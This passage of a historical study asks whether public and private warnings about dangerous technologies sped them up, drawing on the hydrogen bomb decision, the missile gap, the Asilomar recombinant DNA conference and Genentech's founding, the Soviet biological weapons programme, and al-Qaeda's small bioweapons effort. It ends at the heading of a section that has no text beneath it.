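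The report also contained reasons for building the bomb. The advisers gave a determined effort a better than even chance of success within five years, and estimated that an aircraft could carry a weapon hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs. While warning against the hydrogen bomb, they recommended more investment in atomic weapons, urging the Commission to study new plants for making atomic explosives and to work harder on weapons for the battlefield.

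McMahon told Teller that the report made him sick. In a letter to Truman of about five thousand words, he accepted that the weapon was horrible but argued that its horror might protect the country. "If we let Russia get the super first," he wrote, "catastrophe becomes all but certain." But McMahon had supported the project before the advisers met, so their warning cannot have converted him.

The Atomic Energy Commission was split, according to its memorandum to Truman, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949). Three members opposed the weapon for the time being. Strauss and Gordon Dean proposed approaching Moscow secretly about international control and, if that failed, going ahead, provided the military agreed. In *The United States Military Position* (1949), the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States not to.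 They added that this and other military considerations decisively outweighed any moral objection.

### How the secret came out, and what Truman decided

On 1 November Senator Edwin Johnson mentioned the Super on a New York television programme while complaining that scientists could not keep secrets. Newspapers missed the remark until the Washington Post reported it on 18 November. Truman ordered an end to the leaks, but in mid-January the columnist Drew Pearson discussed the dispute on the air and the New York Times covered it on the front page. By the end of the month, senior members of Congress were publicly demanding the bomb.

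On 31 January 1950 Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defence took a recommendation to the White House. The meeting lasted less than ten minutes. Truman said that the United States should never use such weapons but that Russian behaviour left no choice except to make them. When Lilienthal began to object, Truman interrupted him and said that a quiet study would have been possible if Senator Johnson had not spoken, but there was now so much excitement that he had to go ahead.

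The Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) records that Truman had ordered the Commission to keep working on every kind of atomic weapon, the hydrogen bomb among them. The same day, he ordered a review of national strategy because of the Soviet Union's probable atomic bombs and possible hydrogen bombs, according to the order quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*.

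The Soviet test explains this decision much better than the advisers' warning. The campaign for the Super was under way more than three weeks before the advisers met, and they met partly because of it. If their advice affected the timing at all, it seems to have slowed the decision. Lilienthal told Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, that if the Commission had supported the Super in November, nobody would have considered the wider issues. The delay did little harm because Los Alamos had kept working. Henry Smyth, one of the commissioners who had opposed the Super, told Congress in January that the research had not suffered seriously.

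Publicity may have hurried Truman in the last few weeks, as he said himself. But the press was reporting a dispute that the Soviet test had started, and the resulting pressure came mostly from people who feared a Soviet hydrogen bomb. Truman would probably have made the same decision somewhat earlier without the advisers' report. If the Soviet test had not happened, he might not have learned about the Super for some time, although Los Alamos was already planning a fusion experiment for 1951.

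### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear weapon to another continent, and on 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. On 7 November a panel first headed by the lawyer H. Rowan Gaither gave President Dwight Eisenhower a secret report warning that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. The panel recommended about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, including many more missiles and a national system of fallout shelters. The Washington Post obtained the report's main conclusions in December.

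The alarm grew in 1958. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, later recalled that the secret forecasts peaked that summer. *Are you really in a race?*, drawing on his memoir, reports that the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem. He and another young colleague stayed out of RAND's generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect.

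By Ellsberg's account, he learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had four ICBMs, all at one site, against about forty American ones. US intelligence sharply cut its estimate of Soviet launchers on 21 September 1961, to between 10 and 25. Belfield's essay dates the estimate to 7 June, which is too early, because the June estimate still allowed for 50 to 100 launchers. By any of these counts, the Soviet force was far smaller than the several hundred missiles forecast in 1958.

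Ellsberg also came to doubt that the Soviet Union was planning world conquest. It could have built many more missiles in the years after its first test, when a large force might have let it destroy the American bombers or threaten to, but it had chosen not to. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had helped create the false impression of a large missile force by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

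Belfield concludes from Ellsberg's account that well-meaning experts twice persuaded the United States to race for a weapon when the other side was not racing, first for the atomic bomb during the war and then for the ICBM. He thinks the second race brought forward the development and stockpiling of ICBMs by around five years, because the Soviet Union began its own build-up about five years later.

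### Did the experts speed up the missiles?

The Gaither Report came too late to have started the American missile programme. Eisenhower had given the ICBM top national priority in September 1955, and the United States made its first, failed attempt to fly one on 11 June 1957, before the first successful Soviet flight and Sputnik. In January 1958 he told Congress that the country had until recently spent only about $1 million a year on long-range ballistic missiles, but had spent more than $1 billion on them in 1957. Most of that growth came before the report was delivered.

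Other experts are more likely to have influenced the programme. Early in 1955 a secret panel under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, urged Eisenhower to give the ICBM the priority he granted it that September. Killian's panel was also worried about a Soviet surprise attack. This supports Belfield's general point that experts' fear of a rival helped to speed up missile development, but the effect would have come more than two years earlier and from a different warning.

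Sputnik makes the Gaither Report's influence harder to measure. A month before Eisenhower received the report, the satellite had shown the world that Soviet rockets were powerful, so Congress and the newspapers would have demanded more missiles anyway. Eisenhower resisted much of the panel's advice, including the shelter programme, and total defence spending rose only modestly. The figures below are for fiscal years, which then ended on 30 June, and are not adjusted for inflation.

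| Fiscal year | National defence spending |
|---|---|
| 1955 | $42.7 billion |
| 1956 | $42.5 billion |
| 1957 | $45.4 billion |
| 1958 | $46.8 billion |
| 1959 | $49.0 billion |
| 1960 | $48.1 billion |
| 1961 | $49.6 billion |
| 1962 | $52.3 billion |

From 1959 to 1961, the government spent about $6 billion more than if it had held spending at the 1958 level. The panel's $44 billion, spread evenly over five years, would have added about $26 billion in the same period. Total spending therefore rose by much less than the panel wanted. Money may still have moved from other weapons to missiles within those totals, and Eisenhower did expand the missile programmes after Sputnik.

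Five years is therefore too long an estimate for the development of the missile itself. The first successful American test flight over the full range was in November 1958. A five-year delay would have moved it to late 1963, more than six years after the Soviet Union had flown its own. The estimate is more plausible for the number of missiles the United States built. But as Belfield told a reader, the country did not slow down after learning the truth about the missile gap. President John Kennedy, who had campaigned on the gap, later approved a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Because the build-up continued after the gap had disappeared, fear of the gap cannot have been its only cause.

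Belfield gives another example to support his argument. In the mid-1950s American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviet Union had only 30 M-4 bombers in 1956 and never built more than 93.

Bush and Groves made the opposite mistake when they guessed that a Soviet atomic bomb was about twenty years off. The hydrogen bomb, which came between Belfield's two main cases, does not fit his pattern because the Soviet Union was also working on one. It tested its first thermonuclear device in August 1953, nine months after the first American test. When another reader raised the problem of counterexamples, Belfield agreed that his essay could not show which kind of mistake was more common. He had meant it as a cautionary tale for people who believe they are in a race.

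## The Asilomar conference and the start of the biotechnology industry

Scientists make recombinant DNA in a test tube by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. When a bacterium takes in this DNA, it copies the DNA every time it divides and may also produce the protein that the added gene encodes, such as human insulin.

In July 1974 eleven American biologists publicly asked their colleagues to stop some experiments with recombinant DNA, because an altered bacterium might escape and spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance. Two of the eleven, Stanley Cohen of Stanford University and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, were already helping Stanford patent the technique. Less than two years later Boyer co-founded Genentech to make medicines with it. No enemy power was racing to clone genes, so the investment cannot be explained by fear of an enemy getting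 there first, which drove the nuclear programmes. If the warnings attracted money, they probably did so by drawing attention to the technique, or by leading to safety rules that made it respectable.

### The experiment that Mertz gave up

The idea of making medicines by transplanting genes into cells is older than the objections to recombinant DNA. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025, *Journal of the History of Biology*) traces it to a November 1969 research proposal by Peter Lobban, a Stanford graduate student. Lobban suggested that cells carrying transplanted genes could mass-produce human hormones.

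In June 1971 Janet Mertz, another Stanford student, attended a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. She told the class that she planned to put genes from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 can cause tumours in laboratory animals, and Robert Pollack, who taught the course, feared that the bacteria might carry a cancer gene into people. He privately urged her supervisor, Paul Berg, to stop the work. Berg saw no real danger at first. But Mertz gave up the experiment, and that winter Berg suspended the whole line of research in his laboratory.

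Mertz had doubts about genetic engineering, partly because of a public warning from Harvard scientists who had isolated a single gene in 1969. She later left recombinant DNA research, so the field lost a gifted scientist partly because of the warnings. Before she left, she made the technique much easier. In 1972 she and a colleague, Ronald Davis, found that an enzyme from Boyer's laboratory left sticky ends when it cut DNA, so almost any two pieces could join. By June she had made hybrid molecules that could in theory have multiplied inside bacteria, but she sterilised them instead of testing whether they would.

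In November 1972 Cohen and Boyer discussed Mertz's published method at a conference in Hawaii, and by March 1973 they had used it to clone DNA from bacteria. Yi argues that the halt in Berg's laboratory inadvertently gave them the chance to do this first. If Mertz would otherwise have succeeded in June 1972, Pollack's warning delayed the first cloning by about nine months. But she might well have failed. In a panel discussion recorded in the Science History Institute's *The Emergence of Biotechnology* (1997), Boyer recalled that he and Robert Helling had tried to clone DNA that summer using a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from the same family as hers. He said that the molecule was terrible to work with and that the experiments failed completely.

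Boyer announced the successful result at a scientific meeting in June 1973. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) describes both excitement and immediate concern among the scientists there, who voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The enthusiasm and the warning started at the same time because the same talk prompted both.

John Morrow, a fellow student of Mertz's, had seen what happened to her project. When he proposed cloning an animal gene with Boyer and Cohen, he chose a frog gene, partly because it was unlikely to worry anybody. By October 1973 it was multiplying in bacteria, making it the first animal gene ever cloned. The bacteria were also copying it into RNA, the first step towards making a protein. Even Mertz was impressed, and wrote to a colleague, "Think of the possibilities."

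### How Stanford came to seek a patent

In April 1974 Berg convened a small panel for the Academy to decide whether the new experiments posed a serious problem. Morrow's result helped persuade the panel to call for a moratorium, because it suggested that bacteria could carry almost any gene, including dangerous ones. One member, David Baltimore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told Victor McElheny of the *New York Times* about the frog experiment.

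McElheny's article appeared on 20 May under the headline "Gene transplants seen helping farmers and doctors". It described bacterial factories that might produce large supplies of insulin but did not discuss the hazards. The Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg, also at Stanford, said the work "may completely change the pharmaceutical industry's approach" to making insulin and antibiotics.

Niels Reimers, who ran Stanford's technology licensing office, read the article after the university's news director sent him a copy. In an interview, *Stanford's Office of Technology Licensing and the Cohen/Boyer Cloning Patents* (Reimers, 1998), he recalls telephoning Cohen, who thought the work important but wanted no patents. Reimers replied that drug companies would not spend heavily on developing a medicine without some protection from competitors. He added that Stanford could use licences to make companies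 follow safety rules. Cohen eventually agreed.

The public call for a moratorium came two months later, so it cannot have prompted Reimers's interest. The private discussion of hazards played a small part, because Baltimore knew of the frog experiment through Berg's panel. But Reimers would almost certainly have heard about the experiment anyway, because he received a press release on it from Stanford's medical centre later that day.

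Reimers was speaking 23 years later, and he and Cohen disagreed about how soon Cohen had expected the technique to make money, but the documents support the main points. Cohen filed a formal description of the invention with Reimers's office on 24 June 1974. In August Reimers wrote to the patent manager of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had paid for much of the research, and promised that Stanford would take the "utmost care" to prevent misuse. He conceded in the same letter that the main protection would have to come from scientists' own restraint.

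Between those two dates, on 26 July, the biologists' public warning, known as the Berg letter, appeared in *Science*. It asked for a voluntary halt to experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or that joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, until an international meeting could assess the risks. It also advised caution in cloning other animal DNA. Boyer and Cohen both signed it. Stanford applied for the patent in November, a week before the legal deadline.

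Berg was very upset when he learned of the patent application. In February 1975, shortly before the international meeting, Reimers discussed it with Stanford's biochemists, who worried about how it would look for the university to tell others to "go slow" while claiming the technique for itself. They considered giving the invention to an outside body or abandoning the application. Cohen promised to take no personal profit. In June 1976, when scientists at an MIT conference challenged him about the patent, he answered that Stanford would require its licensees to follow the government's safety guidelines. He then told Reimers that he would not object if the university dropped the patent effort.

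The patent did little for safety, because Stanford did not receive it until 2 December 1980, when the NIH had already been relaxing its guidelines for two years. The safety argument was more useful to Stanford in defending the application against critics. Without the moratorium, Stanford would have had much less criticism to answer, so the Berg letter seems to have done more to put the patent at risk than to encourage it.

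### Three and a half days at Asilomar

The meeting opened on 24 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 scientists came, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. Baltimore told them at the start that they would not discuss the genetic engineering of human beings or the military uses of the technique. According to Grace, the organisers included the promise of the research in the programme, partly because they thought scientists would get bored if they heard only about risks. The journalists therefore heard a good deal about what the technique could do.

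Most of the participants voted to resume the research under strict rules, and the moratorium, which everyone seems to have observed, ended after seven months. The NIH did not issue its guidelines until the summer of 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how they worked. Each kind of experiment required a level of physical containment, from P1, which meant ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower before leaving. Many experiments also required weakened bacteria. At the middle of the three levels of biological containment, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory.

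### How Swanson found Boyer

Genentech was already in business when the guidelines appeared. Its other founder was Robert Swanson, a young venture capitalist who had become interested in recombinant DNA after a lunch with the Nobel laureate Donald Glaser. Swanson had tried to persuade Cetus, a Berkeley company his employer had invested in, to adopt the technique, but Cetus thought it was too risky. By the end of 1975 he had lost his job, and he began calling scientists.

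Boyer told the 1997 panel that, as he remembered it, Swanson made a list of people who had been in the news in connection with genetic engineering and called them in alphabetical order. Boyer was the first to say yes. Some of that news must have concerned the hazards, since the Berg letter and Asilomar were the best-known events in the field. The warnings may therefore have helped Swanson decide whom to call. They probably did not give him the idea of starting a company, because he had already tried to interest Cetus in the work.

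*Herb Boyer*, a short account by Kleiner Perkins, the firm that first invested in Genentech, gives a different version, in which Swanson had been following Cohen's and Boyer's research. In that case, the warnings would explain even less. Both versions come from people recalling a success, and Boyer cautioned the audience that his memory was not always accurate.

Boyer's reasons for agreeing also had little to do with safety. He needed money for the young researchers in his laboratory, and he thought the techniques for recombining, sequencing and chemically synthesising DNA had matured at the same time. Hughes (2011), in *Genentech*, adds that Boyer and Cohen had seen from the beginning that bacteria might produce insulin and growth hormone. Yi emphasises that the patent office provisionally accepted most of Stanford's claims on the process in March 1975, a month after Asilomar, and that this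 encouraged Boyer to start a company.

Swanson and Boyer founded Genentech in April 1976, and the venture capital firm Kleiner & Perkins invested $100,000. Tom Perkins, one of its partners, later said he had thought the firm would probably lose the money. He was worried that the science would not work.

| Date | Sum | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 1976 | $100,000 | Kleiner & Perkins's first investment in Genentech |
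| Early 1977 | About $850,000 | Genentech's second round of private investment |
| 1978 | $50,000 a month | The drug company Eli Lilly, for Genentech's insulin work |
| October 1980 | $35 million to $39 million (accounts differ) | Genentech's first public sale of shares |
| March 1981 | More than $100 million | Cetus's first public sale of shares |

The largest sums came six years or more after the Berg letter. By then Genentech had announced that its bacteria could make two human hormones, somatostatin in December 1977 and insulin in September 1978, and the Supreme Court had ruled in June 1980 that companies could patent living organisms. Other start-ups followed: Biogen in 1978, Amgen in 1980 and Chiron in 1981. The 1974 warning could still have had some influence, but investors in 1980 had much more recent reasons to be interested.

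### The ban in Cambridge and the race for insulin

The clearest effect of the warnings was to slow some university research. In the summer of 1976 Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Alfred Vellucci, the city's mayor, held public hearings, and on 7 July the city council voted for a three-month halt to all P3 and P4 work on recombinant DNA, which it later extended. In January 1977 a panel of residents recommended that the research go ahead with extra precautions. The council agreed in February but kept the ban on P4 experiments.

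These dates mattered because three groups were trying to clone the gene for human insulin. Walter Gilbert, who later co-founded Biogen, led one at Harvard, and Howard Goodman and William Rutter led another at UCSF. Both groups wanted to copy the natural gene, and the guidelines required a P4 laboratory for work with human DNA, which few universities had. Gilbert's group went to one in Britain in 1978 but cloned only a rat gene there.

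At UCSF, researchers had cloned the rat gene early in 1977 using a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified. They discovered the mistake on 4 February, worked with the material for another month, and then destroyed it. Rutter told the 1997 panel that the controversy had made him think harder about risks and benefits, and was one reason he turned to developing a hepatitis B vaccine. That work later led him to help found Chiron. In his case, the rules appear to have shifted investment to a different product a few years later.

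Genentech, the third competitor, used a synthetic gene instead of a natural one. Boyer arranged for Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, two chemists at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles, to build it from chemicals. The guidelines dealt mainly with the danger that fragments of animal or viral DNA might carry unknown genes. A synthetic gene contained only what the chemists had put into it, so Genentech could avoid the strictest containment. Riggs recalled in 2005 that the controversy over safety "actually influenced a change in the plan". Yi argues that without Asilomar a different group might have won.

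That seems right about the race, but safety was not the only reason for using synthetic DNA. Boyer had already worked with Riggs and Itakura and admired their methods. He remembered the synthetic insulin gene as part of the original business plan. Swanson finished that plan in March 1976, before the NIH issued its guidelines and almost a year before the trouble at UCSF. The Asilomar recommendations were already public, though, and could have influenced the choice. Somatostatin came first for technical reasons, since it is a very small protein and a sensitive test for it existed. The NIH had already refused Riggs's request to fund the somatostatin work.

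The guidelines applied only to research that the government funded. This exemption, which some critics expected to give private companies a different advantage, did not help Genentech much in its first years. The company had no laboratory of its own until 1978, and it spent its first $100,000 on work in Boyer's laboratory at UCSF, which had to follow the guidelines. Genentech also submitted some of its later projects to the NIH's advisory committee, according to George Rathmann, Amgen's first chief executive, who had studied Genentech's plans.

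Rutter recalled that Eli Lilly had been paying both Genentech and UCSF to compete. If Genentech had lost, Lilly could have bought an insulin process from the university. The guidelines may therefore have determined which group received the contract without adding much to total investment in genetic engineering. They may even have delayed human insulin, since the UCSF group had the rat insulin gene in early 1977 and could have started on the human one that year without the rules.

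### Did the rules make biotechnology respectable?

Berg later suggested that scientists' early caution might have contributed much to the technology's success. The National Library of Medicine similarly holds that the moratorium briefly slowed research, but that a common set of rules then helped research proceed and calmed the public. Politicians proposed many federal, state and local controls in the 1970s, but none of the federal bills became law. If Congress had passed a strict one, investors might have stayed away.

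Whether this counts as acceleration depends on what it is compared with. If the alarm had spread but scientists had never met at Asilomar or accepted any rules, Congress might have written harsher ones, so the guidelines would deserve credit for protecting the industry. If Pollack, Berg and the others had never warned anybody, politicians would have had less reason to propose controls, and the industry would have needed less protection. Berg's argument works well for the first case but is much weaker for the second, which is the one that matters for judging the effect of the warnings as a whole.

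Businessmen in the new industry remembered the rules mainly as an obstacle. Rathmann said that Amgen had benefited from starting late, because by then the NIH had relaxed the guidelines so much that none of the company's projects needed the committee's approval. Rutter listed several changes that had encouraged scientists to start companies around 1980, including plentiful venture capital, the Supreme Court's decision on patents, and the Bayh–Dole Act, which let universities patent discoveries made with government money. He also listed the failure of a bill to regulate the research and the gradual loosening of the guidelines. If strict rules had reassured investors, their loosening would be unlikely to appear on his list. *Biotechnology and the transformation of vaccine innovation* also attributes the industry's business model to changes in patent policy that began in the late 1960s, before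 the controversy.

The large drug companies are a useful test of the idea that a warning advertises a technology's power. They could hardly have missed the publicity, and they had plenty of money. Yet in about 1975 Rutter, a consultant to Abbott Laboratories, failed completely to persuade the company to start a genetic engineering programme. Merck's head of research, Roy Vagelos, expected the technique to be useful for only one or two vaccines. Eli Lilly wanted a way to make insulin and showed little interest in anything else. *The commercial roots of the genomic commons* notes that drug companies did pay for some research in university laboratories. But they left most of the early risk to start-ups.

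Without the warnings, Reimers would probably still have read about the frog gene in May 1974, and Stanford would have had an easier time patenting the method. Swanson was already looking for a way to sell the technology and might have found Boyer or another scientist through the research papers alone. University laboratories would have gained at least the seven months of the moratorium on the experiments it covered, and more on work with human genes. On this evidence, the industry would have started at about the same time or a little sooner, though Genentech might not have led it. The biologists who later called for other moratoriums took Asilomar as their model, and they cared less about its effect on investment than about the fact that scientists had stopped.

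## Biological weapons: the Soviet programme and al-Qaeda

The Asilomar conference of February 1975 left aside the military uses of genetic engineering. The Soviet government had secretly decided more than three years earlier to make weapons with it, but Western warnings had little to do with the Soviet programme. In 1999 al-Qaeda began a biological weapons programme that was tiny by comparison. One of the group's leaders had just written that they had noticed these weapons because their enemy kept talking about them. His message provides the best-documented case of a warning drawing interest in a technology.

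### How biologists won over the Soviet leadership

The Soviet Union began its biological weapons programme in 1928. By the late 1960s some officials in the Ministry of Defence thought that it was achieving nothing and that nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up its offensive programme, partly because the weapons had little military use. His announcement may have strengthened the Soviet doubters' position.

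Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist, did the most to change the leadership's mind. He became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties, and soon afterwards was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, writes that Ovchinnikov knew Soviet biology was far behind the West's and feared the gap would widen. He probably concluded that only the promise of weapons would bring in enough money to close it. Former colleagues remembered him saying that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas allows that the quotation may be apocryphal.

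In 1970 or early 1971 Ovchinnikov reportedly sent the Central Committee a memorandum arguing that the new biology was vital to national defence and needed state support on the scale of the nuclear project. This account comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected from the programme in 1989 and knew of the memorandum only from friends in the Academy. He said that Ovchinnikov had modelled it on a physicist's 1938 appeal to Stalin for nuclear weapons, but the date is doubtful, because physicists did not learn of fission until January 1939. Georgy Flyorov's 1942 letter fits the description better.

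According to Zilinskas, the biologists told the Politburo that the Soviet Union had to respond to similar American work. If so, they were giving a private warning based on fear of a rival and, like Szilard, asking for money. But Szilard sincerely feared a German bomb, whereas several of Ovchinnikov's colleagues thought he had no personal interest in weapons and wanted political influence and funds to hand out to the scientists he favoured.

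Ovchinnikov also needed the army. His ally there was General Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor who had directed the weapons programme since the 1950s and wanted to save it from the doubters. In 1971 a secret edict gave high priority to military biotechnology. In testimony published in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), Milton Leitenberg, an expert on biological weapons, dates the Central Committee's approval of a "massive expansion" to the very end of that year. Less than four months later, in April 1972, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections. The programme continued in secret for about twenty years and became the largest in the world.

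### Warnings, science or mistrust

The Berg letter, the American biologists' call for a moratorium, appeared in July 1974, some two and a half years after the Soviet decision, so neither it nor the later Asilomar conference can have prompted that decision. The Soviet government had also created Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian organisation that did much of the work, three months before the letter. The publicity might have encouraged later spending, but Western warnings are not among the six factors Zilinskas lists behind the programme.

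Western science had more influence. Aleksandr Baev, a colleague of Ovchinnikov's, helped to found the first Soviet laboratory for the genetics of microorganisms. He recalled that he was alerted to the field by a paper in *Nature* in November 1969 by Jonathan Beckwith of Harvard, whose team had isolated a single gene, and by the news that the US Congress had granted $10 million to support genetics. Beckwith's team had also issued the public warning that troubled Janet Mertz, but Baev mentioned only the paper and the money. He was looking back after many years, but his account suggests that a Soviet biologist could see the importance of the research without anyone telling him it was dangerous.

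Mistrust helped persuade the soldiers. The United States destroyed its biological weapons between 1970 and 1972 in front of American and foreign reporters. When the Soviet health minister visited the former weapons laboratories in August 1972, he complained that the tour was superficial. Former Soviet weapons scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that they all had to attend briefings where the KGB, the security service, said the Americans were still developing such weapons. The KGB's leaders probably knew this was false. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to the General Staff, which helped the generals win money for their projects.

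A 1970 article in an American army journal may also have helped Smirnov. It speculated about future biological weapons that would harm some ethnic groups more than others. A Soviet officer would probably have assumed that a military journal needed official approval to print such an article. Zilinskas is sure that Smirnov saw it, but he infers this from Smirnov's position and has no record that he did.

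American intelligence made the mistrust worse. It used a Soviet general secretly working for the United States, and other agents, to feed Moscow false reports that the American programme had continued. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov’s Run*, asked whether this deception had been "a little too clever". Soviet leaders stepped up their own work in January 1973, at about the time the reports were arriving. According to the Bangor Daily News' *book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas believe the false impression of a continuing American programme may have led to the great expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. The deception explains the Soviet programme's growth better than its origin, since the main decision came in 1971.

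Scientific progress in the West prompted Soviet biologists to ask for support for similar work, and mistrust helped them get it. Without Ovchinnikov, the Soviet military would probably still have taken up genetic engineering, because it tried to copy almost every new American technology, but it might have done so several years later. This account rests on incomplete evidence, because the Soviet documents remain secret and the scientists who have talked lacked the security clearance to know how the top leaders reached their decision.

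### Al-Zawahiri's message

The evidence about al-Qaeda is more direct. In Kabul in late 2001, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Alan Cullison bought two computers that the seller said had come from the office of Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. They contained a message to Atif dated 15 April 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy. The Combating Terrorism Center, a research institute at the US military academy at West Point, quotes the message at length.

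Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book about biological and chemical weapons and was passing on its main points. Although these weapons were extremely dangerous, he wrote, the group had noticed them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy had done so by saying again and again how worrying it was that such weapons were simple to make. He added that they were as destructive as nuclear weapons. He was describing how a warning can both draw attention to a weapon and signal its power.

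He and Atif started a chemical and biological weapons programme the following month, code-named "Yogurt". History News Network's *Al Qaeda at the Office* (2004) quotes Cullison as calling its budget of $2,000 to $4,000 a "proposed start-up budget", so the group may not have spent it all. Within months al-Zawahiri complained of "wasted effort and money", though this first effort seems to have been to make a chemical weapon.

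The group then looked for trained scientists, as al-Zawahiri had recommended. It found a Pakistani microbiologist who attended conferences, collected papers and asked for more money, but would not do the laboratory work. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His replacement was a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree. Al-Qaeda never used a biological weapon. The American-led invasion of Afghanistan in late 2001 ended the weapons work there, and the Malaysian police arrested the former captain that December.

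Experts disagree about how far al-Qaeda's programme got. Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, concludes that the group probably never reached the stage of laboratory work. A presidential commission judged in the same year that the programme was more advanced than American intelligence had realised before the war, but questioned the reliability of some of its sources. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, says that the group did obtain anthrax. Even on that view, al-Qaeda was some way from a usable weapon.

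### Leitenberg's case against the warnings

Leitenberg's first charge against the American officials who warned about bioterrorism in the 1990s is that they exaggerated the threat. They described terrorists as if they had the abilities of governments, and often said that an attack was a matter of when, not whether. Experts outside government exaggerated too. In 2001 a Johns Hopkins centre and three other groups ran an exercise that assumed smallpox would spread about three times as fast as it had in the past. That year the director of the World Trade Center bought protective suits for the staff after security advisers said that chemical and biological attack was "the coming wave".

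Leitenberg supports this charge well. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with far more money than al-Qaeda, tried for four years to make biological weapons and failed. Some of the people he criticises replied that governments would not pay for defences unless officials made the danger sound urgent. Gerald Epstein, a security expert, told Congress in 2005 that what terrorists could do then mattered less than what they would be able to do by the time the defences were ready. By then, Congress had provided almost $30 billion for biodefence in about four years. Leitenberg feared that some of the research funded by this money would come close to weapons development and weaken the treaty.

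His second charge is that the exaggeration was "almost certainly the single greatest factor" in terrorists' interest in the weapons. His main evidence is al-Zawahiri's message, which he connects to a television appearance by the defence secretary, William Cohen, in November 1997. Cohen held up a bag of sugar and said that much anthrax could kill half the people in Washington. A photograph of Cohen with the bag was allegedly also found in Afghanistan.

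The connection to Cohen is plausible but unproven. Al-Zawahiri did not name him or any other official, and he wrote seventeen months after the broadcast. George Tenet, then the director of the CIA, later traced al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. The cult's own work on biological weapons counts against the larger claim. It ran from 1990 to 1994, before the years in which Leitenberg finds the worst exaggeration, so at least one group became interested without that exaggeration.

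### What al-Qaeda already wanted

Al-Qaeda's leaders wanted weapons of mass destruction long before al-Zawahiri wrote to Atif. Wesley (2005), in *Al-Qaeda’s WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan*, reports that they had debated such weapons and at first saw them as a way to deter the United States. In late 1993 or early 1994, a member of the group helped arrange a purchase of uranium in Sudan for $1.5 million, at least 375 times the later budget for Yogurt. He did not know what happened afterwards. Harmouch writes that the group paid and that a test showed the uranium was genuine, but Wesley thinks swindlers deceived the group in several such deals.

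In 1998 bin Laden called acquiring these weapons a religious duty. Mowatt-Larssen, a former CIA officer who led the American search for al-Qaeda's weapons, argues in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* that this made them a top priority for bin Laden's lieutenants. He also doubts that ease mattered much to al-Qaeda's leaders. He says they chose weapons to suit their targets, and al-Zawahiri once cancelled a fairly simple poison gas attack on the New York subway because he wanted "something better".

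The message is still consistent with this history. Wesley says that al-Qaeda concentrated on nuclear weapons until about 1999 and then began a biological programme, perhaps out of frustration. American warnings may have suggested biological weapons to the group, which would explain why it chose them, but it already wanted to kill on a large scale.

Al-Zawahiri's message is much better evidence than a founder's recollection years later. He wrote it privately, a month before the programme began, and had no obvious reason to flatter American officials. He did have a reason to persuade Atif, though, and the enemy's fear was a useful argument. The message shows that one leader believed the warnings had drawn his group's attention to these weapons, but not that al-Qaeda would otherwise have ignored them, since he could have learned about them from the Tokyo attack or from the book he was reading.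 The warnings may have brought the programme forward by a year or two, but that is a guess.

### When the audience wants the harm

A few thousand dollars would hardly count as acceleration in an ordinary industry, but spending is a weaker measure for a terrorist group, because even a small programme could kill many people if it succeeded. A warning that a technology is dangerous gives an investor at least some reason to stay away, such as lawsuits, regulation or conscience, but the danger attracts a group that wants to cause mass deaths. In Ding's model of two rival laboratories, confirmed danger is a further reason not to hurry, whereas al-Qaeda would have seen it as a benefit.

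Claims that a weapon is easy to make are especially risky when they reach groups like al-Qaeda, because they suggest that an attempt would take little effort and be worthwhile. In al-Qaeda's case the claims were also misleading. They may have drawn its leaders into a project that wasted their time, but officials could not have counted on that. Officials could have argued for vaccines, hospital beds and disease surveillance without such claims, by citing the danger of influenza. Leitenberg points out that it killed an average of 36,000 Americans a year between 1977 and 1999, and that health officials were already warning of a pandemic.

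## Later calls for a halt in biology: virus research, edited embryos and mirror bacteria

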